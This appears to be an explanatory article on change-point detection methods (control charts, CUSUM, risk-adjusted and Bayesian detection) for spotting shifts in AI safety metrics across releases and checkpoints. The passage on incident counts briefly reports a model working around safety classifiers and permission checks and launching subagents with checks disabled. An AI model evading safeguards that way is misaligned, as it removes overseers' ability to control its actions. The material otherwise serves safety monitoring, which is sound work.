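# Change-point detection for shifts in AI safety metrics across model versions and training checkpoints

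## What is measured, and what counts as a change

Change-point detection is the branch of statistics for deciding whether the process behind a series of measurements has shifted, and when. Statisticians developed much of it for factory inspection, where a machine that slips out of adjustment produces more defective parts. Developers, auditors and regulators of AI face a similar problem when they measure how often a model misbehaves, then measure again after the model changes. For example, if one version of a chatbot responds harmfully to 0.4% of a set of harmful requests and the next version to 0.9%, they have to decide whether the model has become less safe.

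The percentages alone can't show whether the two versions differ in risk. If the developer put 1,000 requests to each version, the percentages represent 4 and 9 harmful answers. If the versions were equally risky, 13 harmful answers would split at least that unevenly by chance about 27% of the time. With 10,000 requests each, the same percentages represent 40 and 90 harmful answers, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 tries. Even then, the difference may come from a change in the test rather than in the model.

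The developer wants to know the risk parameter, which is the true rate at which a model does something unsafe under stated conditions. Nobody observes this rate directly, and it depends a good deal on those conditions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the safety report released with the model in September, gives results for harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. The model gave harmful answers to 5.33% of requests sent through the programming interface (the API) without a system prompt, and to 0.47% on the claude.ai website, where a system prompt adds safety instructions. The same model weights therefore have two risk parameters, which differ more than tenfold.

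The standard error is the typical amount by which a rate measured on a finite sample differs from the risk parameter. For a rate p measured on n independent requests, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). If each version above faced 1,000 requests, the standard error is about 0.2 percentage points for the 0.4% version, 0.3 for the 0.9% version and 0.36 for the difference between them. A common rule treats a gap as a real shift if it exceeds two standard errors, and the observed gap of 0.5 points is about 1.4. Statistical power, the probability that such a rule detects a shift that did happen, is low here. If the true rates were exactly 0.4% and 0.9%, the rule would detect the rise only about a quarter of the time. The formula also leaves out errors by the judge (the AI model that scores the answers) and the effect of how the testers word the prompts.

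When measurements keep arriving, the analyst compares each one with a baseline, the earlier behaviour. A false alarm is a signal when nothing has changed. *Two Types of Errors When Using SPC*, a text on statistical process control, calculates how often this happens in the standard case. If a stable process yields normally distributed data, a point falls more than three standard deviations from the average with probability 0.0027, so a false alarm occurs on average once every 1/0.0027, or about 370, observations. A team that checks one metric daily would see roughly one false alarm a year, or about one every two and a half weeks if it checks twenty unrelated metrics daily.

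Detection delay is the number of observations between a real change and the alarm. If each monthly test has a one-in-four chance of catching a shift, the alarm comes at the fourth test on average. Tighter limits would shorten that wait but cause more false alarms.

### Four kinds of series

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training and can score each one. The resulting series is long, often hundreds of points, but noisy. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, evaluated the final 30 checkpoints of models with a billion parameters on ARC Challenge, a multiple-choice test. Accuracy varied over a range of 1.7 percentage points, although little should have been changing so late in training.

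They also trained ten models that differed only in their random starting weights and ten that differed only in the order of the training data. Across benchmarks, the spread in scores among those runs closely tracked the variation among the last checkpoints of a single run (R² of 0.82 and 0.86), so a developer who can afford only one training run can still estimate the noise. These benchmarks tested capability, and safety scores may be more or less noisy. Training is also meant to change the model, so the baseline in a series of checkpoints is seldom flat.

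Scores at successive releases make a much shorter series, with only five models in each harmful-request table in Anthropic's cards. Each score is based on many prompts, and the stated margins are mostly 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points. On the bare API, the share of harmful answers was 2.54% for Claude Opus 4.8, 3.06% for Fable 5, 3.66% for Opus 5 and 5.33% for Fable 5.1. This could be a steady climb or a jump at the end. It could also partly reflect the mixing of two product lines that Anthropic tests under somewhat different settings. The Opus figures average over runs with and without extended reasoning, while the Fable figures include only runs with it.

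A tester can also put the same questions repeatedly to one model in service, choosing the interval and extending the series for as long as the budget allows. Results can change between releases because a served model is more than its weights. In its June 2026 card, Anthropic noted that it updates system prompts and safety classifiers on a different schedule from the models, and described its results for Fable 5 as a snapshot of early June. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, adds that the documents a system retrieves, the tools it calls and its refusal policy can shift after deployment. Xie also lists the users and their prompts, though a tester with a fixed set of questions would not detect changes in those.

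Incident counts from actual use reflect the users, but they are sparse. When Anthropic monitored internal use of Mythos 5.1, the sister configuration of Fable 5.1, it found the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, or launching subagents with those checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. At such rates, a small team could go weeks without logging an incident, and a week without one provides little information.

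A count also can't be interpreted without its exposure, the amount of use in which incidents could have occurred. If there are three incidents in a million conversations one month and six in three million the next, the count doubles but the rate falls by a third. Better monitoring can also raise the count even if the model hasn't changed.

### Abrupt, gradual and temporary changes

*Change-Point Problems* (2011), a set of statistics notes, considers a property that is usually constant and, if it changes, changes abruptly. The change-point is the point in the series where it changes. This description suits a version swap. For example, the risk parameter is 0.4% on Monday and 0.9% on Tuesday, when the new model goes live.

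Other changes are gradual or temporary. Users may slowly learn which phrasings get past a model's refusals, raising the harmful-answer rate from 0.4% to 0.9% over a year, or about 0.04 points a month. Comparing neighbouring months would not reveal this drift, and a method that looks for a single break will tend to report a date somewhere in the middle, even though no abrupt change occurred then. If a safety filter instead fails for two days and the rate jumps from 0.4% to 5% before an engineer fixes it, the average for a thirty-day month is 0.71%. An analyst could easily mistake this for a modest rise in the risk of the model itself.

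It also matters whether the analyst is looking back over finished data or watching new data come in. For finished data, *Change-Point Problems* describes a likelihood-ratio test. The analyst calculates the probability of the data assuming one rate before a given date and another after it, divides that by the probability assuming a single rate throughout, and takes the logarithm. If there were 4 harmful answers in 1,000 requests before the date and 9 in 1,000 after it, twice that logarithm is about 2.0, which is below the usual cutoff of 3.84 that allows false alarms 5% of the time. For 40 and 90 harmful answers in 10,000 requests each, it is about 20, which is well above the cutoff.

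The 3.84 cutoff holds only for a date fixed in advance. An analyst with two years of monthly results and no date in mind will try all 23 possible breaks and keep the one with the largest ratio, which will exceed 3.84 by chance far more often than 5% of the time. As the notes point out, the standard theory no longer applies, and the search needs a higher cutoff.

Monitoring scores as they arrive differs from analyzing them afterward because the analyst must decide at every step whether to raise an alarm or wait for more data. Xie defines the alarm time as the first moment when a statistic computed from all the scores so far exceeds a threshold. The analyst sets the threshold from the baseline to keep false alarms acceptably rare. CUSUM, a running total of evidence for a shift, is one such statistic. Analyzing the scores afterward usually dates a change more accurately because it can also use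 data from after the change, but by then the unsafe version may have been in service for months.

### Why pooled data mislead

Estimating risk requires deciding which data to count, and that depends on whether and when the risk changed. Suppose a model is tested on 1,000 requests a month for a year, and its risk parameter is 0.4% for the first six months and 0.9% for the next six. Pooling the year's tests should give a rate of about 0.65%, which was not the true rate in any month. If users send a million such requests the next month and the risk parameter is still 0.9%, the pooled rate predicts 6,500 harmful answers when the expected number is 9,000.

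More data makes the pooled rate look more trustworthy, even though it is wrong for both periods. With 12,000 requests, its standard error is about 0.07 percentage points, and the usual 95% interval runs from roughly 0.51% to 0.79%, which excludes both the old rate and the new one.

Discarding old data whenever a change is suspected makes estimates less precise if nothing has shifted. An analyst who keeps only the last six months of a year's data loses half the evidence, which makes the standard error about 40% larger. This loss is serious for rare harms, where a year may yield only a handful of cases.

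### How model versions differ from a factory line

The useful question is usually whether a known update changed a particular risk. The hypothesis that nothing has changed is not very interesting when a developer has just replaced the model on purpose. A factory line, by contrast, makes thousands of nominally identical parts, and its operators want the process to stay the same. Model versions are few, so a time to false alarm of 370 observations is not very informative for a series of five releases.

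The date of the possible change is known, so the analyst need not search for it, but often must still search many metrics for a shift. Sixteen policy areas in seven languages make 112 combinations. An analyst who tested each at the 5% level would expect five or six apparent shifts even if the update changed none of them.

Developers can also give the old and new versions exactly the same test. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) did this for nine product families, running predecessor and successor on the same 40 scenarios with the same four judges. The rate of misconduct fell in five successors and rose in four. Forty scenarios is a small sample, and of the four increases, the paper bases its claim on those in the Grok and GPT families. Even so, the results are a reason not to assume that newer versions are safer.

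A matched test can show changes that the overall rate hides. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models, proposes measuring drift between consecutive versions as the probability that a request gets a different type of outcome from the new version than from the old, where the types include answering, abstaining and escalating. If an updated model answers ten requests out of 1,000 that it used to decline, and declines ten that it used to answer, the refusal rate stays the same but the drift statistic is 2%. The statistic doesn't show whether the change was for the better, and it misses changes in the content of an answer, but it is useful for picking out requests that somebody should read.

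Some evidence suggests that such offsetting moves are common. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) compared versions of two small open models, Llama and Qwen, on an accuracy test. Each net gain combined items that had become reliably easier for the model with others that had become reliably harder. In all, 21% of items changed for Llama and 28% for Qwen. Asking each question only once would have missed 42% of the items that changed. It is an open question whether safety tests on the largest models behave this way. If they do, the harmful-answer rate could stay stable while a model becomes dangerous on requests it used to handle well.

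The risk parameter needs a careful definition because an update may change both how often a model refuses and how harmful its answers are. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) tracked harm ratings across eight releases and found that the newer GPT and Claude models refused less often than the older ones, while the newer Qwen model refused more. The study's scale put refusals in the lowest harm category, so a model can look safer on it by declining more requests, even if the answers it does give are no less harmful.

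Developers often revise the test along with the model. For the June 2026 card, Anthropic rewrote its prompts on violence to focus on operational help with mass attacks. In July it added a set of adversarial election conversations, and in September it replaced its tests on influence operations with new ones that count partial assistance as harmful. Developers have good reasons to make these revisions, since old tests become outdated, but each one can cause a break in the series that has nothing to do with the model.

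Such a break can be large. Fable 5's harmless-response rate on claude.ai is 98.51% in the June and July cards but 99.54% in the September card, though the model is the same. The gap is about seven times the margin of error given in June. Anthropic attributes differences of this kind to "routine evaluation updates". The model's bare-API score is 96.94% in all three cards, so the cause was probably something particular to the claude.ai set-up. Anyone who compared Fable 5.1's September score of 99.53% with Fable 5's June score would conclude that the new model had cut harmful answers by two thirds, even though the two models are level in the September table.

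## Theory: control charts and CUSUM

Suppose a developer scores every new checkpoint on the same test. The oldest rule for deciding when such a series has shifted is the control chart, which Walter Shewhart of Bell Labs proposed in a 1924 memo. The analyst plots each measurement in order, draws a centre line at the baseline and limits three standard deviations above and below it, and investigates any point outside the limits.

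### Shewhart's chart

For a proportion, the limits are p₀ ± 3√(p₀(1 − p₀)/n), where p₀ is the baseline rate and n the number of answers in each batch. With a baseline of 1% and batches of 500 answers, one standard deviation is 0.445 percentage points and the upper limit is 2.33%. A batch normally contains about 5 harmful answers, and the chart signals at 12 or more.

The usual model for incident counts is the Poisson distribution, which describes independent events at a constant rate. Its variance equals its mean, so the limits are c ± 3√c, where c is the expected count. A service with an expected count of 4 incidents a month has an upper limit of 10. In a month with three times the usual exposure, the expected count is 12 and the upper limit rises to about 22. The lower limit is below zero whenever the expected count is under 9, so a chart of rare harms can't signal an improvement.

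The chart detects large shifts much faster than small ones. If the harmful-answer rate jumps from 1% to 5%, the first batch of 500 has an over 99.8% chance of containing the 12 or more harmful answers that trigger an alarm. If the rate rises only to 2%, each batch has a 30% chance of triggering an alarm, which takes 3.3 batches on average, or about 1,660 answers. If it rises to 1.5%, the chance is 8% per batch and the average wait is 13 batches.

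The Shewhart chart is slow to detect small shifts because the analyst judges each point alone. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) call this "information loss" in their survey of the field, *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*. For example, five batches with 9, 11, 8, 11 and 11 harmful answers would all stay inside the limits. Together they contain 50 harmful answers where the baseline predicts 25, and a total that high would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 tries. Xie, Zou and colleagues also report a result by Pollak and Krieger that, for a given rate of false alarms, the chart maximizes the probability of catching a change at the moment it happens. That makes it a sensible choice for monitoring a safety filter that might fail outright.

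The three-standard-deviation rule also gives more false alarms on rare failures than a normal curve suggests, because small counts are skewed. If the rate of harmful answers stays at 1%, a batch of 500 will exceed the limit, with 12 or more harmful answers, about once in 190 batches rather than the once in 740 expected from a normal curve.

The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) chart combines the latest batch with earlier ones. It plots Zₜ = wxₜ + (1 − w)Zₜ₋₁, where xₜ is the latest batch's rate and the weight w is commonly between 0.05 and 0.25. With w = 0.2, the latest batch counts for 20% of the average, the one before it for 16%, and earlier batches for progressively less. In the long run, averaging multiplies the standard deviation by √(w/(2 − w)), which is one third here, so the upper limit for batches of 500 falls from 2.33% to 1.44%. After a rise to 2%, the expected average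 passes that limit at the third batch, and after a rise to 1.5%, at the tenth. The chart responds more slowly to a very large jump, because a single bad batch moves the average only a fifth of the way toward that batch's rate.

### Deriving CUSUM

E. S. Page proposed CUSUM in 1954 as a way to use all the relevant past observations. The modern derivation starts from two hypotheses about each observation x, which has probability f₀(x) at the baseline and f₁(x) after the shift the analyst wants to detect. The log-likelihood ratio, log(f₁(x)/f₀(x)), uses the natural logarithm and is positive if the observation is more likely after the shift and negative if it is more likely at the baseline. If the observations are independent, their probabilities multiply, so their log-likelihood ratios add. The sum over a stretch of data measures how much better the shift explains the data than the baseline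 does.

An analyst who knew the date of the change would start adding there. CUSUM handles an unknown date by taking the starting point that makes the total largest, with zero as the value if no stretch has a positive total. This sounds like a lot of recalculation, but the best stretch ending today is either yesterday's best stretch plus today's observation, or nothing. The whole search therefore reduces to one line:

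Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + log(f₁(xₜ)/f₀(xₜ))), with S₀ = 0.

The analyst raises an alarm when Sₜ reaches a threshold h. The last time Sₜ was zero is an estimate of when the change occurred.

In *Quickest Change Detection*, Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012) explain the rule in terms of drift. The average step is negative before the change, so the sum keeps falling back to zero, and positive afterwards, so the sum climbs. Without the reset at zero, a long safe period would push the sum far below zero, and the evidence of a real change would first have to offset that deficit.

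For pass-or-fail answers, with a baseline failure rate p₀ and a shifted rate p₁, the steps are:

- a failure adds log(p₁/p₀);
- a pass adds log((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)), which is negative if p₁ is the higher rate.

For Poisson counts, suppose y incidents occur in exposure e, and the baseline and shifted rates per unit of exposure are r₀ and r₁. The step is then y log(r₁/r₀) − (r₁ − r₀)e, which accounts for exposure without a separate adjustment. With a baseline of 4 incidents per million conversations and a shifted rate of 8, each incident adds 0.693 and each million conversations subtracts 4. Six incidents in one million conversations therefore give a step of +0.16, but six in three million give −7.84.

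Both versions detect a rise. To detect improvements as well, the analyst runs a second sum with a p₁ below the baseline. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, a paper on surgical outcomes, describes this method. CUSUM charts are routine in industry and have an international standard, ISO's *Control charts* (2021), which covers both measured quantities and pass-or-fail data.

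### An example: from 1% to 2%

Suppose the baseline harmful-answer rate is 1% and the developer wants to know if it doubles. Each failure adds log(0.02/0.01) ≈ 0.693 to the sum, and each pass adds log(0.98/0.99) ≈ −0.0102. About 68 passes cancel one failure, so the sum tends to climb if more than about one answer in 69 is harmful.

To average at least 10,000 answers between false alarms, the developer sets the threshold at log 10,000, or about 9.21. In an invented series of eight checkpoints with 500 answers each, the rate doubles after the third checkpoint. The developer updates the sum once per checkpoint.

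| Checkpoint | Harmful answers in 500 | Step | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −2.26 | 0 |
| 2 | 7 | −0.15 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | −1.56 | 0 |
| 4 | 9 | +1.25 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 11 | +2.66 | 3.91 |
| 6 | 8 | +0.55 | 4.46 |
| 7 | 11 | +2.66 | 7.12 |
| 8 | 11 | +2.66 | 9.78 |

The alarm comes at the eighth checkpoint, the fifth after the change. The last five counts are the ones from the earlier example, none of which would have triggered Shewhart's chart.

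### How long detection takes

The delay depends on how much evidence each observation carries on average, and the measure of this is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average log-likelihood ratio when the data really do come from the shifted process:

D(f₁‖f₀) = Σ f₁(x) log(f₁(x)/f₀(x)), summed over all possible observations.

The divergence D is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. For a rise from 1% to 2%, each answer has only two possible outcomes, so D = 0.02 × 0.693 − 0.98 × 0.01015 = 0.0039 per answer.

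The delay formula combines this with Wald's identity. Under this identity, when a sum stops at a random time, its average total equals the average step multiplied by the average number of steps. The total at the alarm is roughly h, and the average step after the change is D, so the average delay is roughly h/D.

What remains is to choose h. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, set out an argument by the statistician Gary Lorden. Imagine starting a separate test at every observation, each of which adds up log-likelihood ratios from its own starting point and stops if the total reaches h. If nothing has changed, the probability that any one of these tests ever stops is at most e⁻ʰ. The CUSUM alarm is simply the earliest stop among them all, and Lorden proved that the average time to this earliest stop is at least eʰ. A threshold of h = log γ therefore guarantees an average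 of at least γ observations before a false alarm. Putting the two parts together gives the rule:

detection delay ≈ log(time to false alarm) / D(f₁‖f₀).

In the example, the delay is 9.21/0.0039, or about 2,350 answers, which means five checkpoints of 500. Because of the logarithm, making false alarms ten times rarer adds only log 10/D, or about 590 answers, to the delay. The divergence has a much stronger effect on the delay, and the divergence falls steeply as the shift gets smaller.

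### What Page, Lorden and Moustakides established

In 1954, Page introduced the CUSUM rule and a way to judge it. He measured a scheme by the average time to an alarm when nothing is wrong and the average time to an alarm when the process is bad from the start. He had no proof that his rule was the best available.

*Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution* (Lorden, 1971) gave the first such proof. No method can have the shortest delay for every possible date of change, so Lorden compared methods by their worst-case delay, which is the average delay for the least favourable date and the least favourable data before it. If a method's average time to false alarm is at least γ, its worst-case delay is at least (log γ)/D, apart from terms that become negligible as γ grows, and CUSUM attains this limit.

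Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, removed the restriction to large γ. If the analyst sets the CUSUM threshold so that the average time to false alarm is exactly γ, no other method with an average at least that long has a shorter worst-case delay by Lorden's measure.

Veeravalli and Banerjee call Lorden's measure "somewhat pessimistic", which seems fair, because the worst case for CUSUM is a change that arrives while the sum is at zero, and a higher sum is already closer to the threshold. Other criteria favour other methods. The Shiryaev-Roberts procedure, for example, adds up the likelihood ratios over all possible starting points, whereas CUSUM takes the largest. Bartroff and Tartakovsky cite a 2009 comparison in which CUSUM was faster at detecting changes early in the series and Shiryaev-Roberts was faster for late ones. Bayesian methods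 additionally assume a probability for each possible date of the change.

### The guarantee is loose for rare failures

The threshold log γ is safe, but it is much higher than necessary for rare failures. Lorden's argument allows for a new chance of a false alarm at every answer. In the example, the sum can leave zero only when an answer is harmful, and it then takes a couple of hundred answers to fall back. It therefore leaves zero only about once every 320 answers, and each time it has roughly a 1-in-12,500 chance of reaching 9.21 before it returns. The true average time to a false alarm is about 320 × 12,500, or 4 million answers, while the developer asked for 10,000.

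The first-order delay is more accurate. If the developer updates the sum after every answer, the average delay at this threshold is about 2,160 answers, slightly less than the formula's 2,350. A developer who wants an actual rate of one false alarm per 10,000 answers can lower the threshold to about 3.35, which cuts the average delay to about 670 answers, less than a third of the delay under the rule. The threshold is therefore worth finding by simulation, which takes a few lines of code, with log γ as a ceiling. Moustakides' result also applies to a threshold found this way.

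A CUSUM can be compared fairly with Shewhart's chart by calibrating it to the same false-alarm rate. With batches of 500 answers, Shewhart's chart gives a false alarm about every 96,000 answers and takes 1,660 answers on average to detect a doubling from 1% to 2%. A CUSUM with the same false-alarm rate has a threshold of about 5.5 and takes about 1,200 answers, which is a modest saving for a shift of this size.

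Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*, tested both kinds of chart on medical AI. The team, mostly at the US Food and Drug Administration, checked the images reaching a diagnostic model for ones of the wrong type. They found three-standard-deviation limits more useful for flagging individual images and CUSUM quicker at detecting small, persistent drifts. In a simulation with 100 chest X-rays a day, their framework detected a rise in the share of wrong images from 0–1% to 3–5% within two days. The share more than doubled, however, and images of the wrong type were easy to recognize, whereas harmful answers from a language model are harder to score.

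### When the baseline is uncertain

The guarantees above assume that the analyst knows f₀ exactly, but a developer may have only one earlier checkpoint to estimate it from. If that checkpoint gave 10 harmful answers in 1,000, the estimated rate is 1%, with a standard error of 0.31 percentage points. The true rate could easily be 1.3%. The threshold of 3.35, which should give 10,000 answers between false alarms, would then give only about 2,800. The extra alarms would come from the error in the baseline estimate, but the developer would be investigating them as possible shifts.

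Self-starting charts compare each new batch with all earlier data, so they need no separate baseline phase, and the baseline improves as data accumulate. For pass-or-fail data, the analyst can test whether the newest batch has more than its share of all the failures so far. Suppose three checkpoints of 500 answers each gave 16 failures in total and a fourth, also of 500, gives 11. If the failure rate has not changed, the fourth checkpoint should have about a quarter of the 27 failures, or 6.75. The analyst can calculate the probability of any given excess from the counts alone, without knowing the true rate. A CUSUM can then add up these comparisons.

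The weakness of a self-starting chart is that data from after a change enter the baseline. If the rate doubles from 1% to 2% after 1,500 answers and the chart does not signal at first, the running baseline will have risen to about 1.6% after another 2,000. The gap between the baseline and the new rate is then much smaller, and the chart may never signal. A shift that comes early in the series, before there is much of a baseline, is the hardest to catch, and this is the common situation with AI versions.

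Mei (2006), in *Sequential change-point detection when unknown parameters are present in the pre-change distribution*, fixes the acceptable detection delay at a given shifted distribution and then tries to make false alarms as rare as possible. The usual design instead fixes the frequency of false alarms at one known baseline. Mei's approach suits a regulator who can't specify what is normal for a model but can name an unacceptable rate of harmful answers.

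### When answers are not independent

The derivation of CUSUM assumes that observations are independent, but answers from a safety test are often correlated. If a developer collects 500 answers by asking 50 questions ten times each, a model that fails on one question will probably fail on most of its repeats. Ten failures in a row add 6.93 to the sum. Two such questions close together would push the sum past the alarm threshold of 9.21, even though the developer has found only two weaknesses.

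A second kind of dependence arises because all the answers from one checkpoint come from the same weights. If safety scores fluctuate between checkpoints, as benchmark scores did in the work of Heineman and colleagues, asking more questions per checkpoint will not average out this variation. A CUSUM updated after each answer will count the fluctuation as evidence of a shift.

The theory extends to dependent data. Xie and colleagues describe a generalized CUSUM in which f₀ and f₁ become the probabilities of each observation given all the previous ones. Under technical conditions it keeps the same kind of delay formula, with the long-run average evidence per observation in place of the KL divergence. This method is difficult to apply because it requires a believable model of the dependence. A cruder approach is often enough. It treats each question as one observation, or each checkpoint if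 random variation between checkpoints dominates, and estimates the variation from the data. The resulting series is much shorter, but its length better reflects the amount of independent evidence.

### When the size of the shift is unknown

The CUSUM in the example is designed to detect a rise to exactly 2%. It will also catch larger rises, though a sum designed for them would do so faster. It is less effective for smaller rises, because the sum climbs on average only if more than about one answer in 69 is harmful. A rise from 1% to 1.3% therefore leaves its drift negative. Alarms become more frequent than before, but they still depend on chance clusters of harmful answers.

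The generalized likelihood ratio (GLR) does not fix the alternative rate p₁ in advance. For every possible starting point, the analyst finds the failure rate that best fits the data since then and uses it to compute the log-likelihood ratio. The alarm statistic is the largest value over all starting points. Suppose the last 2,000 answers include 32 harmful ones, a rate of 1.6%. Against a baseline of 1%, the log-likelihood ratio is 2.20 with a fixed alternative of 2%, but 3.08 with the best-fitting 1.6%.

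Lorden's 1971 paper covers this case as well. Bartroff and Tartakovsky explain that, for a broad family of distributions and with a suitable threshold, the GLR version attains the first-order limit log γ/D for every shift size in the range it searches, without the size being specified in advance. Searching over sizes as well as dates requires a somewhat higher threshold, which adds detection delay in the terms that the first-order formula leaves out.

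The GLR also lacks CUSUM's one-line update in most cases, because each new observation can change the best-fitting rate for every starting point. Xie and colleagues describe searching only a recent window of starting points, or replacing the best-fitting rate with a weighted average over possible rates, although the weighted average usually has no simple update either. Lorden and Moshe Pollak later proposed a method that needs less computation, which evaluates each observation using a rate estimated from the earlier ones. For a safety test with a few thousand answers, the full search is fast enough to be practical.

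### Correcting for question difficulty

The pass-or-fail steps also assume that every answer has the same baseline risk. Surgeons encountered the problem this causes before AI evaluators did. *Cumulative risk adjusted mortality chart for detecting changes in death rate*, a study of heart surgery, cites earlier work in which a CUSUM would have revealed excess deaths sooner in a series of operations on newborns, but it describes the plain method as unsuitable for ongoing monitoring of all types of patient and operation together. A surgeon who starts accepting sicker patients will have more deaths even without operating any worse.

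The same thing can happen to a safety test. Suppose a model fails on 0.1% of easy questions and 20% of hard ones. If hard questions make up 5% of the test, the overall failure rate is about 1.1%. If a revision to the test raises their share to 10%, the rate becomes about 2.1%. An ordinary CUSUM would treat this as the doubling in the worked example and would eventually raise an alarm, even though the model had not changed.

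*Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts* (Steiner, Cook and colleagues, 2000) introduced the remedy, a chart that uses a predicted risk p for each patient, estimated from what doctors knew before the operation. The chart tests for a change in the odds of failure relative to that prediction. To test for a doubling of the odds, it uses a step of log(2/(1 + p)) after a failure and −log(1 + p) after a success.

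For a question with a predicted failure rate of 0.1%, a failure adds 0.69 to the sum and a pass subtracts only 0.001. For a question with a predicted rate of 20%, a failure adds 0.51 and a pass subtracts 0.18. A harmful answer therefore raises the sum more when the question is easy, and a safe answer lowers it more when the question is hard. If the predictions are right, the mix of questions can change from month to month without pushing the sum up or down.

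Gombay, Hussein and Steiner (2011), in *Monitoring binary outcomes using risk-adjusted charts*, note that the risk-adjusted CUSUM inherits optimality properties of the original. In simulations by Steiner and Woodall (2016), reported in *Debate*, it detected changes in the rate of adverse events better than the variable life-adjusted display, a widely used plot that follows surgical outcomes case by case. They point out that pooling results over time before assessing them can delay detection. General formulas for the CUSUM's threshold are lacking, so hospitals usually find it by simulation with their own mix of patients. An evaluator would have to do the same with a bank of questions.

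The predictions are the weak point of this method in AI. A hospital can estimate risks from thousands of past operations, and the effect of age or a weak heart changes slowly. An evaluator would have to estimate each question's difficulty from earlier models, but an update can make some questions easier and others harder, as in *Beyond the Mean*. The risk-adjusted sum could then rise or fall because the old predictions no longer fit, even if the total harm had stayed the same. A matched test avoids differences in case mix, so risk adjustment is most useful for live traffic, where users choose the questions.

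## Theory: Bayesian online change-point detection

Bayesian online change-point detection estimates both the probability that the process has changed and the current failure rate. CUSUM signals when to investigate but provides neither estimate. The Bayesian method requires analysts to specify in advance how often they expect changes and which failure rates are plausible after one.

Adams and MacKay (2007) presented the method as a short algorithm in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*. Its central idea is to track only the most recent change. Fearnhead and Liu (2007) arrived at the same idea independently in *Online Inference for Multiple Changepoint Problems*.

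### The recursion

Five releases can be divided into stretches with a constant failure rate in 16 ways, since each of the four gaps may or may not contain a change, but the current stretch can start at only five of the releases. Adams and MacKay call such a stretch a run, and the hidden variable in their algorithm is the run length, the time since the last change. They assume that each run has its own failure rate, independent of the others, so once the analyst knows where the current run began, data from before that point carry no information about the current rate.

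The hazard rate H is the probability, assumed in advance, that a change occurs at any given step. It can vary with the age of the run:

H(τ) = P(run lasts exactly τ steps) / P(run lasts at least τ steps).

The hazard rate is usually set to a constant. A rate of 0.1 per release means an average of ten releases between changes. Adams and MacKay used 1/250 for daily stock returns and 1/1,000 for weekly counts of mining disasters.

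The algorithm holds a weight for every possible run length r. When an observation x arrives, it takes five steps:

1. For each r, calculate π(r), the probability of x given the data in a run of that length.
2. Multiply the weight of r by π(r) and by 1 − H. The result is the new weight of run length r + 1, because the run has grown.
3. Multiply the weight of r by π(r) and by H, and add up these products over all r. The sum is the weight of run length zero, because the run has ended.
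4. Divide every weight by the total, which turns the weights into probabilities.
5. Add x to the data for each run that has grown, and start the empty run from the prior.

The third step can lead to programming errors because, in Adams and MacKay's indexing, a run length of zero means that a change comes just after x. The observation x therefore provides no evidence about that change. With a constant hazard rate H, the probability of run length zero is H whatever the data. Evidence of a change first appears one observation later, in the probability of run length one.

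Fearnhead and Liu index the change differently. If x is the first observation of a new run, they score it under the prior for new runs. The weight of a new run is then H × π₀(x), where π₀(x) is the probability of x averaged over the rates the prior allows. The example below uses this version because it is easier to follow with a few releases.

### Pass-or-fail answers and incident counts

The recursion is fast if the prior is conjugate, meaning the updated distribution belongs to the same family as the prior. The analyst can then summarize each run with two numbers.

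For pass-or-fail answers, the conjugate prior is the Beta distribution. Beta(a, b) has an average failure rate of a/(a + b), and after k failures in n answers it becomes Beta(a + k, b + n − k). The probability of k failures in the next n answers follows the Beta-binomial distribution:

P(k) = C(n, k) × B(a + k, b + n − k) / B(a, b),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n and B is the beta function. This formula supplies π(r) for each run, with that run's own a and b.

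For incident counts, the conjugate prior is the Gamma distribution. With shape a and exposure b, it has an average rate of a/b, and after y incidents in exposure e it becomes Gamma(a + y, b + e). The probability of the next count follows the negative binomial distribution:

P(y) = Γ(a + y) / (Γ(a) y!) × (b/(b + e))ᵃ × (e/(b + e))ʸ,

where Γ is the gamma function. Adams and MacKay applied this form to British coal-mine explosions that killed ten or more men between 1851 and 1962.

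The Gamma-Poisson form accounts for exposure automatically. Suppose the current run has 12 incidents in 3 million conversations, the prior is Gamma(1, 0.25) with exposure in millions of conversations, and the hazard rate is 0.1 per month. The probability of a change is about 19% if the next month has 10 incidents in 1 million conversations, but about 4% if it has 10 incidents in 3 million.

### Five releases

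Suppose a developer runs 200 prompts on each of five successive releases and finds 4, 4, 4, 12 and 12 failures. The hazard rate is 0.1. The prior for a new run's failure rate is Beta(1, 49), which has a mean of 2% and puts a 5% probability on rates above 6%. To keep the arithmetic short, we start by assuming that the first three releases belong to one run.

That run has 12 failures in 600 answers, so its distribution is Beta(13, 637). It gives a probability of 0.22% to exactly 12 failures in the next 200 answers. A new run gives the same result a probability of 1.39%. The data therefore favour a change by a factor of about 6.4, and the odds of a change after the fourth release are:

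(0.1/0.9) × 6.4 ≈ 0.71, or a probability of about 42%.

At the fifth release, the current run may have begun at the first, fourth or fifth release. If it began at the fourth, the developer has already seen 12 failures in 200 answers from that release, and the probability of another 12 at the fifth is 7.9%. That probability is 1.4% if nothing has changed since the first release, or if a new run starts at the fifth.

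| Start of the current run | Probability after release 4 | Probability after release 5 | Estimated failure rate after release 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release 1 | 58% | 19% | 3.5% |
| Release 4 | 42% | 77% | 5.6% |
| Release 5 | – | 4% | 5.2% |

The probability that the rate has changed since the third release is therefore about 81%.

The probability is only 42%, even though the failure count tripled, because the prior odds were nine to one against a new run and the new-run hypothesis did not predict 12 failures especially well either, since it allowed almost any low failure rate. If all four releases had the same rate, the fourth would have 12 or more of the 24 failures less than 1% of the time, but that calculation measures only how badly the no-change hypothesis predicts the data. It leaves out the prior odds and how well the alternative predicts the data, both of which affect the Bayesian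 result.

### How much the assumptions matter

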